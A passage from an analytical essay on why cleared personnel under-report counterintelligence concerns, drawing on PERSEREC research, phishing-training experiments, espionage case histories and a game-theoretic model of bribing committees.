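They also feared what a report would do to a colleague. Supervisors said human resources had a sliding scale of punishments, whereas the security office either left a clearance alone or took it away. Once they had reported somebody, they could no longer help that person. Employees feared for themselves as well, because colleagues somehow found out who had made a report.

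One supervisor forced herself to tell an investigator that she doubted whether a particular woman should hold a clearance. Officials dismissed her concern, and soon afterwards the woman had a breakdown. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before doing anything like that again.

The defense analyst with the consulting client would share some of these worries, because she also has to interpret a vague rule and would lose control of the matter once she reported it. She has no colleague to protect, but she has more to fear for herself. Several officials said that management, security staff and employees disagreed about whether people who disclosed a problem and sought treatment had any safe harbor. An employee can hardly count on leniency if the officials who receive reports can't agree on this.

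### How often people report

Wood and Marshall-Mies also collected the few figures that existed. Kramer and colleagues (2001), also at PERSEREC, had reviewed 4,721 reinvestigation files from four agencies. When investigators interviewed supervisors, they learned something relevant in 2 to 5 percent of cases, depending on the agency, compared with 1 to 3 percent for coworkers. They rarely interviewed former spouses, but learned something relevant in 16 to 29 percent of the cases where they did.

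These percentages are easy to misread because most employees have no serious problem, so an honest supervisor usually has nothing to report. A yield of 3 percent would be excellent if 3 percent of employees had a problem their supervisor knew about, but poor if 20 percent did. The figures for former spouses suggest that people closer to an employee know more or feel less loyalty, but investigators may also have sought out former spouses in more troubled cases.

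A 1992 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, comes closer to a true reporting rate because it asked people what they had seen before asking whether they had reported it. Of the 13,432 federal employees who answered, 23 had seen somebody take a bribe or kickback, and 78 percent of them reported it. The rate was 53 percent for theft of federal funds, 37 percent for theft of property, and 35 percent for using an official position for personal benefit. People seem to report serious offenses more often, but only 23 people had seen a bribe or kickback, and a bribe may also be harder to explain away.

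Half of those who saw any of the fraud, waste or abuse covered by the survey reported it, up from 30 percent in 1983. The board's researchers thought a 1989 law protecting whistleblowers might partly explain the rise. Still, two-fifths of those who reported said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it. People who kept quiet gave reasons such as thinking nothing would have been done, fearing reprisals, or not knowing what to report.

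In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) used records rather than anyone's memory. They looked for serious events in five other Defense Department data sources, then checked whether the same person had a matching report in the system that tracks clearances. The table gives their most generous count, which allows six months between event and report, or up to two years for criminal investigations.

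| Event already on record | Number of events | Share with a matching security report |
|---|---|---|
| Positive military drug test | 64,918 | 9 percent |
| Arrest | 687 | 14 percent |
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 19 percent |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 20 percent |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 34 percent |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 35 percent |

Dickerhoof and colleagues conclude that between 65 and 99 percent of such events went unreported. The 99 percent figure is for discharges, and it counts a discharge as reported only if a matching report appeared in the month before it, under one particular heading. The lower figure in each range is therefore fairer, but even by that figure, security staff had no record of most of these events.

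Reluctance to inform on a friend cannot explain why positive drug tests went unreported, because the testing program sends each positive result to the person's commander within six days. Commanders may have wanted firmer proof, or may have filed a report mainly when it supported a decision to discharge someone, which would explain why drug discharges were reported at a much higher rate than positive tests. They may also have dealt with some cases locally, which the data can't show. A reporting system can therefore fail after the first person has spoken up, and the analyst's account of a dubious consulting firm could likewise go no further than whoever first receives it.

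Dickerhoof and colleagues suggest that drug tests and other criminal records could feed into the clearance system automatically, bypassing the commander. They give failure to report blackmail as an example of something that is hard to detect unless a friend or confidant reveals it. Automatic feeds would not work for recruitment approaches, because there is no record of an approach until the target creates one.

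### A short list of acts

Two scholars who reviewed the research for PERSEREC in 2001 disagreed about whether improving the rules would increase reporting. Robert Giacalone, drawing on studies of whistleblowing and peer reporting, expected reporting to stay low. He thought it might rise slightly if employees learned exactly what to report, how it related to national security, and what protection they would have. Theodore Sarbin doubted even a slight rise. People learn from childhood, through stories and playmates, that informing on friends is wrong, and he did not believe an appeal to national security would overcome this. He also questioned whether drinking or extravagant spending reveals much about who will become a spy. Both men made an exception for flagrant violations.

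Sarbin's objection is much stronger against coworker reports than against contact reports. When the analyst reports her client, she informs on a man who deceived her. She will feel bound by the rule against betraying friends only if she still thinks he is a friend, though recruiters work hard to make her think that.

Wood and Marshall-Mies proposed a compromise in which PERSEREC would write a short list of serious acts that everyone must report, test it on ordinary staff, and leave personal problems to supervisors and employee assistance programs. In *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers* (2005), Wood, Crawford and Lang then compared the existing rules to see where they overlapped, how specific they were and which took precedence. The resulting list is called Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials, or CORE. The National Counterintelligence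 and Security Center, which recommends CORE to industry and universities on its *Personnel Security* web page, says all the acts on the list are serious and require "little or no speculation."

Such a list could help because people can explain the same act differently. A coworker who saw Jonathan Pollard leave with Top Secret papers reported him, while colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, another spy, assumed he took papers home to keep up with his work. With a list, coworkers would only need to report that someone took the papers and could leave someone else to work out why.

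An article in HSToday objects that the list still requires judgment. One item covers removing classified material "without appropriate authorization," but a coworker often can't know what a colleague is authorized to do. To see whom he is emailing, she would have to stand so close to his screen that she might look suspicious herself. This is a fair criticism of the claim that no judgment is needed, but the list is still an improvement because a security officer can look up whether someone had permission, which isn't possible with loyalty.

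A list limited to unmistakable acts would prompt contact reports too late. It would cover a request for classified documents, where SEAD 3 is already clear, but not the praise, the small favor and the harmless trial report that come before it. The analyst needs a trigger that is early and factual, such as an offer from somebody she has met only online to pay her for writing about her field. She could recognize that without deciding whether the person was a spy. Victoria's rule on invitations outside official meetings works in much the same way. Such a trigger would also catch many genuine clients, so the security office would need enough staff to screen the extra reports.

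It isn't known whether CORE has made people report more. Wood and Marshall-Mies had recommended a tracking system and a regular survey to find out whether their proposals worked. Sixteen years later, Dickerhoof and colleagues wrote that no earlier research had measured the scale of underreporting.

PERSEREC published *Enhancing Supervisor Reporting of Behaviors of Concern* in June 2019, five months before that study, drawing on earlier research and interviews with experts. It recommends a clear, easy and trusted reporting system, and a culture in which people's sense of responsibility outweighs their reluctance to report. The experts wanted clearer policy, training based on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted to hold staff accountable for failing to report, though penalties can discourage late reports. The researchers also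 considered a British set of tools for assessing employees, and judged it a good model for people in high-risk positions but unsuitable for use on all clearance holders.

Much of this repeats the advice from 2003. Without measurements, there is no way to tell whether agencies never followed that advice or followed it and it did little good.

### What briefings achieve

Agencies mostly try to increase reporting through training. PERSEREC's *Foreign Intelligence Threat Awareness Programs* (1998) reviewed briefings on foreign intelligence at 31 federal agencies. PERSEREC surveyed 1,401 audience members and sent its own observers to 61 briefings. Of the audience members, 74 percent gave ratings of excellent or above average, and the observers' figure was 72 percent.

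These ratings mainly measure whether people liked the briefing and thought they had learned from it, not whether anyone later recognized or reported a recruiter. More tellingly, the experts who examined videos, brochures and other materials found that many lacked clear instructions on how and when to report suspicious activity, or an explanation of why it mattered, so an employee could be convinced that foreign spies were a serious threat and still not know whom to call.

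Research on phishing, deceptive emails that get people to click a harmful link or give away a password, has produced much better measurements because an employer can send its staff a harmless imitation and record what each person does. Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten such simulated campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the emails than those who had taken it long before. Training that appeared right after someone clicked lowered the rate of later failures by less than two percentage points on average.

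The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients fell for a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31 percent fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. Most people who reached the training page spent a minute or less on it. Those who completed an interactive version did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The results from Ho and colleagues are a warning against relying on the yearly course that cleared employees must take. If training fails against an email that suits its reader, a recruiter who knows about an analyst's debts and missed promotion has an advantage over it too. But Ho and colleagues measured whether people fell for an email, not whether they reported it. Teaching people a security officer's name and number is easier than teaching them to notice a clever deception. A short briefing could therefore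 make people who become suspicious more likely to report a recruiter, even if it doesn't make them better at spotting one.

### One report can protect many people

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) studied reporting directly. For 15 months, they sent simulated phishing emails to about 14,700 employees of a large company and gave them a button in their email program to report suspicious emails. Almost a third of the employees fell for at least one simulated email. Training shown after a click did not protect people and may have made them more likely to click later, perhaps by giving them a false sense of security.

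The button worked better. Enough employees used it quickly enough for the company to detect new campaigns soon after they arrived. Employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months, and the researchers judged the workload from handling reports acceptable for a large organization.

A company can detect a deceptive email even if most recipients ignore the report button. Suppose each recipient has a 5 percent chance of reporting the email, independently of the others. If 100 people receive it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. With ten recipients the chance is about 40 percent, and with one it is 5 percent. Once someone reports the email, the company can block it for everyone, including those who would have clicked.

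How well this would work against recruiters depends on how many people receive the same approach. A job advertisement that thousands of people see resembles a phishing campaign, and one careful applicant could warn the rest. But the advertisement may look ordinary, with nothing suspicious until the recruiter begins private conversations adapted to each person. The analyst may then be the only one who can report what he said to her. In cases like hers, how likely each person is to report matters much more than it does for phishing.

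Reporting a recruitment approach can also be harder than reporting a phishing email. Someone who reports a phishing email has usually done nothing wrong, feels nothing for the sender, and can hand over the whole message with one click. The analyst would have to describe weeks of conversation on her own phone, admit to undeclared work and perhaps give up a friend. The phishing results therefore probably overstate how many targets of recruitment will come forward. They apply best to the first message from a stranger, before the target has anything to explain.

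### Making it easier to report

No experiment has tested a complete reporting system for recruitment approaches. The best-supported improvements address the reasons people give for staying silent, and the most obvious is a clear rule about what to report. Staff in the focus groups asked for one, and uncertainty about what to report was among the reasons for silence in the Merit Systems Protection Board's survey. Training could also help if it used ordinary cases. Employees told Wood and Marshall-Mies that they wanted small-group discussions about people like themselves instead of auditorium talks about famous spies.

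An easy channel has the strongest experimental support, which comes from the phishing button. A security office could similarly give employees an address for forwarding an odd message or a screenshot from a networking site, with no form to fill in until someone calls back. But the one-click harassment experiment that Lang cites showed that ease alone is not enough. Some employees care more about who receives the report than how they send it. One focus group member said that a security officer she didn't know was the last person she would go to. A security officer who regularly visits the staff may therefore get more reports than one who only publishes an address.

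Feedback addresses the belief that nothing will happen. Focus group members wanted a letter or an email confirming that the security office had received their report, and later they wanted to hear something about the outcome. The office often can't discuss the outcome, because that would reveal an investigation or a colleague's private affairs. But it can always acknowledge the report, and it can tell the analyst whether to keep replying to her client and whom to call if he contacts her again. Local security offices need feedback too. Supervisors in the study said that headquarters never told them what it did with the cases they forwarded.

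Confidentiality matters when people report coworkers because they fear retaliation. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that only security managers know who made a report, if that person asked for confidentiality. Colleagues may still guess who it was, especially when only one person could have seen what happened.

The analyst can't make a contact report anonymously to the security office, because the report is about her, but she can reasonably want to control who else reads it. The Defense Department's directive allows her to report to her supervisor if no counterintelligence staff are available, and her own department has already passed her over for promotion once. A direct line to counterintelligence staff would let her disclose the debts and the outside job without telling the person who decides on her next promotion.

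## What espionage cases show about when reporting works

In surveys and focus groups, people explain why they would or wouldn't report, but espionage cases show what some people actually did. Herbig's 2017 study, the source of the figures on volunteers since 1990, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses between 1947 and 2015.

Herbig worked mainly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and published case histories, and searched several agencies' classified files for missing details. She included people who were convicted, as well as people who fled, died or received immunity before trial if the evidence against them was clear. Because 209 people is a small number, she only compared frequencies.

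Officials are often deliberately vague about how they caught a spy, so if a colleague's report started an investigation, journalists may never have learned of it. Herbig's data, which draw on public sources, are therefore much better evidence of how people began to spy than of whether anyone reported them.

### How known spies began

Herbig sorts the 209 by when they began. She could establish how all but two of them started.

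| Began spying | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by family or friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 (39 percent) | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 (20 percent) | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 (24 percent) | 11 |

Contact reports mainly address recruitment by a foreign service, which is how about 24 percent of the most recent group began spying. That figure is only a rough guide to how many of these people the duty to report could have stopped. SEAD 3's clause on attempts to obtain secrets also covers requests from friends and relatives, and counting those cases raises the share to 41 percent. But 44 percent of the recent group held no current clearance when they began, so some of those recruited may have had no duty to report.

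The share recruited by foreign services was lowest in the 1980s, but that was because the number of volunteers surged. Many of them were young enlisted men who tried to sell secrets and failed. Foreign services recruited an average of 0.8 of these known spies a year before 1980, 1.5 a year in the 1980s and 0.6 a year from 1990 on. The White House's 1985 order on reporting contacts could explain the drop after 1990, but so could the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was the customer in 61 percent of the earliest group's attempts to pass information, and Russia was the customer in only 12 percent of the latest group's.

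### Who is missing from the data

In 2012, the FBI sent Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, a letter that appeared to come from a Russian named Vladimir. It offered him good pay for technical help. Hoffman agreed within hours, later left classified information in a hollow tree, and became one of the 209 people in Herbig's study of spies. The FBI also made a fake approach to Brian Kelley, a CIA officer it wrongly suspected of spying. Kelley reported it the next day, and a study of spies would not include someone for reporting an approach.

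This is a selection effect, which occurs when the thing being studied influences which cases a researcher sees. Suppose foreign services approach 1,000 people with security clearances in each of two countries. In the first, 100 report the approach and 40 agree to spy. In the second, 600 report it and 10 agree. Each country catches half of those who agree, which gives 20 known recruits in the first and 5 in the second. A researcher who studies these recruits will find that hardly any reported the approach in either country, although six times as many targets reported in the second.

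The effect also distorts the 24 percent figure. If each country has 50 other known spies, recruits make up 29 percent of known spies in the first country and 9 percent in the second. The second country's share is lower because its reporting duty works, not because the duty is aimed at the wrong people. A low share of recruits among known spies is therefore weak evidence against contact reports.

The data also omit undiscovered spies, so some of the decline in long spying careers will probably disappear as more people who began after 1990 are found. Of the earliest group, 37 percent spied for five years or more, compared with 26 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 18 percent of those who began later. Herbig calls this decline heartening, but a spy who began in 2005 and is caught by the FBI in 2030 will have had a long career and is not in the data yet. Herbig had to add several early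 spies to her latest edition because they had only recently come to light.

### What friends and colleagues knew

Individual cases can show where a report might have made a difference, though they can't supply the missing rates. Jinchao Wei was a sailor with a security clearance on the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego. On February 14, 2022, a stranger contacted him on social media, claiming to be a naval enthusiast who worked for a Chinese state shipbuilder. Eight days later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*, Wei told a friend in the Navy that the man would pay him $500 to walk the pier and note which ships were docked. Wei added that "this is quite obviously fucking espionage."

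The friend advised him to delete the contact. The next day, Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app he thought was safer, and began to spy. Over the next 18 months he sold the man about 60 technical and operating manuals, along with photographs and details of ships' locations and weapons, for more than $12,000. FBI and Navy investigators arrested him in August 2023. A jury convicted him in August 2025, and in January 2026 a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison.

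When Wei spoke to his friend, he had little to confess, so a report would have done him almost no harm. He had recently had Navy training on how to recognize foreign recruiters, and he evidently learned from it. Better training of that kind would not have helped, because he had already recognized the recruiter. At some point he also read a Justice Department press release about another sailor convicted of espionage, so he had some idea of the penalty. He wanted the money, which is the gain g in the formula c < qF − g, and presumably thought he would get away with it.

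His friend was in a better position to stop him, since the friend stood to gain nothing from the arrangement and heard about it before any harm was done. The Justice Department mentions no report from the friend. He may have thought that deleting the contact would solve the problem without getting Wei into trouble. But deletion would have removed evidence and left the recruiter free to try another sailor, which is why Britain's campaign tells people to report a profile before they remove it. SEAD 3's list of things to report about a colleague does not include foreign contacts.

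Jerry Whitworth's colleagues had much less evidence that he was a spy. Whitworth was a Navy communications specialist. His friend John Walker, a fellow Navy man already spying for the Soviet Union, recruited him in the mid-1970s. For years, Whitworth supplied material that helped the Soviets read the Navy's coded messages. His colleagues saw him take papers home and assumed he was a hard worker. Nobody had told them otherwise, so their silence is easier to understand than that of Wei's friend.

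Walker's family knew far more than Whitworth's colleagues did. In the late 1970s, Walker tried to recruit his daughter Laura, who was in the Army. She refused, but did not report him for years. She would have had to turn in her father, and her husband was threatening to expose Walker if she sought custody of their son. In November 1984, Walker's former wife, Barbara, called the FBI. The agent who interviewed her doubted her story, and the bureau took months to act on it. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, and Whitworth surrendered two weeks later.

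Jonathan Pollard, a civilian intelligence analyst for the Navy, also carried papers out of his office, but a coworker reported him. He had offered his services to an Israeli air force officer in 1984, and in the autumn of 1985 the coworker saw him leave with a package of Top Secret material. His supervisor had already begun to doubt him, and investigators started to watch him. Within weeks, they stopped him with classified documents, and the FBI arrested him outside the Israeli embassy after guards turned him away.

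Pollard's case is the clearest example of a coworker exposing a spy by reporting a visible act. But the report came more than a year after he began spying, and by then he had handed over a very large number of documents. Because Pollard had volunteered to spy, a contact report could have exposed him sooner only if the Israelis had approached someone else first.

### An approach from a former colleague

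Ron Hansen was a case officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) until 2006, when he left for a business that took him regularly to China. On May 24, 2016, he had lunch in San Antonio with two former associates from the agency. Afterwards he stayed to talk to one of them, a DIA case officer, and asked about the agency's sources and methods. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Felony Complaint* (2018), he also said China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) had approached him, and that he "had to give the MSS something to keep stringing them along."

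The officer filed a suspicious incident report and then became an FBI source with the DIA's approval. For two years he let Hansen explain what the Chinese wanted and how to get it to them. In April 2018, Hansen told him they might pay up to $200,000 for the American military's plan for a conflict with China. On June 2, the officer brought two documents classified Secret to a meeting near Seattle's airport. Hansen read them and took notes, and FBI agents arrested him on his way to catch a flight to China.

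The officer's report led to the most serious charge against Hansen, though the FBI had already been investigating him since 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Officer Convicted of Attempted Espionage Sentenced to 10 Years*, the offense Hansen admitted was trying to pass on defense information he had solicited from this officer. Without the officer, prosecutors would still have had evidence that Hansen smuggled cash and kept classified material, but probably not a case for attempted espionage.

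The officer had three advantages over most targets. He recruited people for a living, Hansen openly named a foreign intelligence service, and the officer had accepted nothing from him. The case is still an example of a target reporting an approach promptly, as the duty requires. The public knows about it because Hansen was an American whom the FBI could arrest. If a Chinese officer had made the same approach in Beijing, the target's report might have been just as useful but would probably have stayed secret.

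Hansen had also made reports himself, and he appeared to be doing what a loyal former officer should. In 2015, he voluntarily met FBI agents nine times, not knowing that he was under investigation. He told them that two Chinese officers, whom he knew as David and Martin, had offered him $300,000 a year for consulting, and he suggested that he could work for the FBI as a double agent.

Prosecutors alleged that by then he was already attending conferences for Chinese officials and carrying their money home, and that he received at least $800,000 from China from May 2013 on. At their last meeting with him, in December 2015, the FBI agents told him not to accept the offer and to inform them if the Chinese contacted him again. He kept meeting the Chinese officers and told the FBI nothing more.

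Although it was unjust to treat Kelley's honest report as a trick, Hansen's case shows why investigators worry about tricks. Hansen's account of the approach was at least partly true, so a better interview might not have exposed him, but other evidence could have. Customs officers searched him when he came back from China and found cash, and he gave changing explanations for it. A security office can therefore thank someone for a report and still check it against travel and financial records, without treating the act of reporting as suspicious.

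### Reports that nobody followed up

People usually cite Aldrich Ames as an example of colleagues failing to report warning signs, such as his house and Jaguar. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) gives more examples of things the CIA knew about but did not act on.

While working in Mexico City, Ames began a relationship with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat who was also a paid CIA source. The rules required him to report it, but he did not do so at the time, although some colleagues knew. He disclosed the relationship in November 1983, and in April 1984 he told the agency that they planned to marry. By then he was in charge of counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations. Rosario passed a polygraph, but counterintelligence staff recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive job because he was marrying a foreigner,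 and the head of operations agreed. The committee found no record that anyone did anything further, and Ames was still in the job when he walked into the Soviet embassy a year later.

A transfer would have limited the damage, since that job gave him access to the CIA's operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. But the transfer was recommended because he was marrying a foreigner, which had little to do with why he became a spy. By his own account, he did it because he was in debt. An agency that moved everyone who married a foreigner would mostly disrupt the careers of loyal people. The CIA deserves more criticism for deciding that the risk justified a transfer and then forgetting about it.

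Colleagues did sometimes complain about Ames. In the autumn of 1984, he brought Rosario to agency housing in New York that other officers were using under cover. One officer complained, and a second confronted Ames and told senior managers. Ames moved to a hotel, and someone later told him that he had shown bad judgment, but there is no record of any discipline.

Ames's meetings with the Soviets were an even better opportunity. The CIA and the FBI had approved his lunches with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat, so that he could assess Chuvakhin as a possible source, and he had to report every lunch. But Chuvakhin was carrying messages and money between Ames and the KGB. On June 13, 1985, Ames gave him documents that identified more than ten CIA and FBI sources. After that summer, Ames stopped writing up most of the lunches. The FBI noticed and asked the CIA for the missing reports, but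 nobody made Ames produce them.

Normally, nobody notices a missing contact report, but in Ames's case two agencies knew about the meetings and knew the reports were missing. They could easily have asked him to account for each lunch. He might have lied, but he would have had to invent a consistent series of conversations with a man the FBI was watching.

In 1989, a colleague also reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. The CIA investigated his finances slowly, and for a long time accepted that the money came from the family of his wife, Rosario. Her friends had told investigators in 1984 that the family was wealthy, and the agency had not checked in Colombia. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994, more than four years after the colleague's report.

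The CIA may have been slow partly because it found it hard to imagine a traitor among its own operations officers. In 1986, a presidential advisory board examined how the agency had handled Edward Lee Howard, another former CIA officer who spied for the Soviets. The board blamed the Soviet division's inability "to think the unthinkable." Reporting rules can do little about this, because the people who receive the reports may have the same difficulty.

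In 1996, a colleague of Ana Montes told a security official at the DIA that he felt she might be under the influence of Cuban intelligence, though he had no visible act to report. The official interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he closed the matter. Four years later, the official heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. He remembered Montes and found that details of her career fitted what the FBI knew. Agents arrested her in September 2001.

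Montes spied for another five years after the 1996 report. The official had only a colleague's hunch and her denial, and suspending her on that evidence would have been hard to defend, because many people who arouse such hunches are innocent. The report proved useful later because he had kept his notes and could compare them with the FBI's clues, which he heard about by chance. If those clues had been in a system that the DIA could search, he might not have had to rely on chance.

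Montes could have made a contact report herself. In 1984, a fellow graduate student, Marta Velázquez, introduced her to Cuban intelligence. Montes had a clerical job at the Justice Department at the time and already held a Top Secret clearance. She agreed to help because of her convictions, so a duty to report would probably not have stopped her.

### Coming forward late

Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the American embassy in Moscow, eventually reported himself. In 1985 he began an affair with Violetta Seina, a Soviet woman who worked at the embassy. She introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha," a KGB officer. Lonetree later moved to the embassy in Vienna and continued to meet the KGB. At a Christmas party there in December 1986, he approached the CIA's station chief and confessed.

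Marines in Moscow were forbidden to have such relationships and had to report contacts with Soviet citizens. The ban probably made the duty to report less effective. In the first weeks, when Lonetree had given away no secrets, he could not have reported Seina without admitting that he had broken the rule. His later meetings with her uncle gave him more to hide.

In August 1987, a court-martial convicted him of espionage and sentenced him to 30 years. His own statements were central to the case. His lawyers objected that nobody had warned him of his rights before his first conversations with intelligence officers, but the military's highest court upheld the conviction in 1992. The military reduced the sentence in stages, and he left prison in 1996.

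Lonetree had passed on information about the embassies and the people who worked there, so prosecutors had good reason to charge him. But other guards may have learned from his case that confessing leads to prison. The harm to future reporting is hard to measure because people who decide to keep quiet leave no record. The later reductions in his sentence probably did little to encourage anyone, since people need to know the likely penalty when they are deciding whether to confess.

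In May 1984, Whitworth began writing anonymous letters to the FBI to find out whether he could get immunity in return for exposing a spy ring. The FBI answered through newspaper advertisements and tried to persuade him to meet, but it would not promise immunity to an unknown person. After a few months he stopped writing, and in 1986 a judge sentenced him to 365 years in prison.

Whitworth's letters are consistent with the earlier calculation about late reports, which found that people who expect to escape discovery come forward only if the authorities waive almost the whole penalty. The FBI could hardly promise that without knowing who he was or what he had done. A lawyer could have described the case in more detail without naming him, and this might have produced a deal, although he had done so much damage that full immunity would have been very hard to justify.

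### Comparing the seven cases

| Spy | How it began | Who knew or suspected | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen | Chinese intelligence recruited him | A DIA officer he tried to recruit | Reported him promptly | Officer worked with the FBI for two years until the arrest |
| Pollard | Volunteered to Israel | A coworker who saw him take papers | Reported it | Arrest within weeks |
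| Whitworth | A friend recruited him | Colleagues who saw him take papers | Nothing | Arrest about ten years after he began |
| Ames | Volunteered to the KGB | Officials who noticed missing reports, and a colleague who noticed his wealth | Asked for the reports; reported the wealth in 1989 | Slow inquiries, arrest in 1994 |
| Montes | A fellow student introduced her to Cuban intelligence | A colleague with a hunch | Reported it in 1996 | One interview, then arrest in 2001 |
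| Lonetree | The KGB recruited him through a romance | Lonetree himself | Confessed after about a year | 30-year sentence, later reduced |
| Wei | Chinese intelligence recruited him online | Wei himself, and a friend he told | The friend advised him to delete the contact | 18 months of spying, then arrest |

The Pollard and Whitworth cases are the most useful to compare, because colleagues saw both men take papers but only Pollard's coworker reported it. The difference supports PERSEREC's short list of acts that everyone must report.

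Colleagues reported both Pollard and Montes, but only the report about Pollard described something an investigator could check at once. The report about Ames' wealth could also be checked, since he had bought a house with cash, but it took years to produce a result. So a precise report seems to help only if somebody pursues it. The CIA's failure to insist on the lunch reports Ames hadn't filed also suggests this.

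Wei and the DIA officer each recognized a recruitment approach within days, but the officer reported it and Wei took the money. Recognizing an approach is therefore not enough to make someone report it, though it seems necessary. Neither man had much to admit at that point, but Lonetree's case shows that someone who reports early has little to admit only if the rules allow the relationship in the first place.

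These comparisons are suggestive, but each pair differs in many other ways. For example, Pollard's supervisor already distrusted him, while Whitworth was well regarded, and that difference alone could explain why only Pollard's colleagues spoke up. The seven cases are also famous, and were chosen because they are well documented. Colleagues and investigators have had years to reinterpret what they saw, and knowing that the person was a spy, they may now remember a vague worry as a clear warning.

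A study limited to spies would also miss that a report can meet the conditions that make an office act and still be wrong. Like the report about Pollard, the report about Sherry Chen, the government flood forecaster, came promptly, described a specific set of questions, and led to a vigorous investigation, but she was innocent.

A single case can disprove a general claim. Wei's case shows that people who recognize a recruiter do not always report him, and Hansen's shows that someone who reports an approach may still be disloyal. The DIA officer's case shows that a target's prompt report can help convict a recruiter. None of these cases shows how often such things happen. Even if all seven cases had gone the same way, they could not establish a reporting rate, because they are not a random sample of the people whom foreign services approached.

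A better sample would start with a recruiter instead of a spy. In 2020, Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, pleaded guilty in Washington to acting as an illegal foreign agent. He had advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 résumés, about 90 percent of them from American military and government personnel with clearances. Most applicants had no reason to be suspicious, so few could have been expected to report him. But investigators could identify the smaller number he went on to cultivate and check how many had told a security office before his arrest. That group would include people who refused, people who reported and people who did neither, all of whom are missing from a list of convicted spies.

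## How reporting affects secret offers made to members of a group

Most of the people who answered Dickson Yeo's job advertisements presumably did not know what he said to the others. A recruiter who wants documents loses little by dealing with people one at a time, because a single person with access may be able to supply them. If he wants a decision that several people make together, such as a committee's vote on a contract, he can buy it very cheaply by making each of them a separate, private offer.

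In *Bribing Voters* (2007), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed that an outsider can manipulate a committee's decision at no cost if he can pay more for a vote that changes the result than for one that doesn't. Dal Bó had legislatures, courts and central banks in mind, so any lesson for counterintelligence is an inference from his model.

### A bribe of 5 that does 50 worth of harm

Suppose five officials vote on whether to buy port scanners from a firm that a foreign intelligence service secretly controls, and the purchase needs three votes to pass. Each official suffers 10 units of harm if the firm wins, so without bribes they would all vote no.

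The briber could pay three of them 11 each, for a total of 33. Instead, he privately offers each of the five 11 if her yes vote is decisive and 1 if it isn't. One official's outcomes are then:

| Yes votes among the other four | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| 3 or 4 | −10 | 1 − 10 = −9 |

She is better off by 1 if she votes yes, whatever the others do. The same is true of her colleagues, so all five vote yes. With five yes votes, no single vote is decisive, so the briber pays only 5 in total. Together the officials lose 50 and get 5 back, whereas they would have lost nothing if they had all refused.

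An official who decided alone would want more than 10 to approve the firm, so bribing the whole committee costs half as much as bribing that one person. This is because each of the five members controls only her own vote. Refusing the money won't protect her from the firm winning, since the others may approve it anyway.

The scheme depends on the strong assumptions that the briber can see how each official voted and that the officials believe he would pay the 11. If exactly three accepted, he would owe 33. In an earlier version of the article, Dal Bó (2004) suggests that a long-lived briber, such as a big corporation, might keep its promises to protect its reputation. A recruiter who hides behind an invented consultancy has no such reputation, so his targets have less reason to trust a promise of 11 that he never expects to pay.

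A secret ballot also makes the scheme much harder. If the briber sees only the result, he can't reward individual votes. In the simplest case, he has to promise three officials slightly more than 10 each if the firm wins, which raises his cost from 5 to just over 30.

### What has to follow a report

Suppose one official reports her offer, and the whole committee learns that every member received the same one. The numbers in the table don't change. Dal Bó's result holds for public offers as well as secret ones, because voting yes is best for each member whatever she knows about the others. The five could meet and agree to refuse, but each would still gain 1 by breaking the agreement.

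A no vote from the official who reported doesn't help much, because the other four can still vote yes, and the briber pays 4. If two refuse, the remaining three votes are all decisive, so he pays 33 but still gets his contract. He fails only if three refuse. Publicity alone therefore doesn't defeat the offer, although it often leads to something that can, such as a prosecution or a new vote.

A penalty can work if it falls on the individual. If each official who votes yes loses 4, whatever the result, the briber must cover that too, and his total rises from 5 to 25. If she loses 20, his cheapest plan is to buy only four votes at 21 each, for 84, because nobody is decisive with four yes votes either. But a penalty on the whole committee whenever the firm won would achieve nothing. It would raise each member's loss from the contract, and the briber would promise a larger bonus for decisive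 votes, which he still wouldn't have to pay.

A veto works differently. If the contract needed all five votes, every yes vote would be decisive, and the briber would have to pay 55. Permanent vetoes would also let any member block good decisions, so Dal Bó considers letting the committee switch to unanimity after the offers arrive. His results imply these costs for a committee of five:

| Members needed to demand unanimity | What the briber can do | Approximate cost |
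|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compensate all five | 50 |
| 3 | Pay three members to block the switch | 30 |
| 5 | Pay one member to block the switch | 10 |

The vote on switching has to be secret, or the briber could buy it the same way as the contract. A department could allow the switch only if somebody had reported an approach and the security office found the report credible. The office would have to check the report before the rule changed, because a member who merely disliked a contract might invent an approach.

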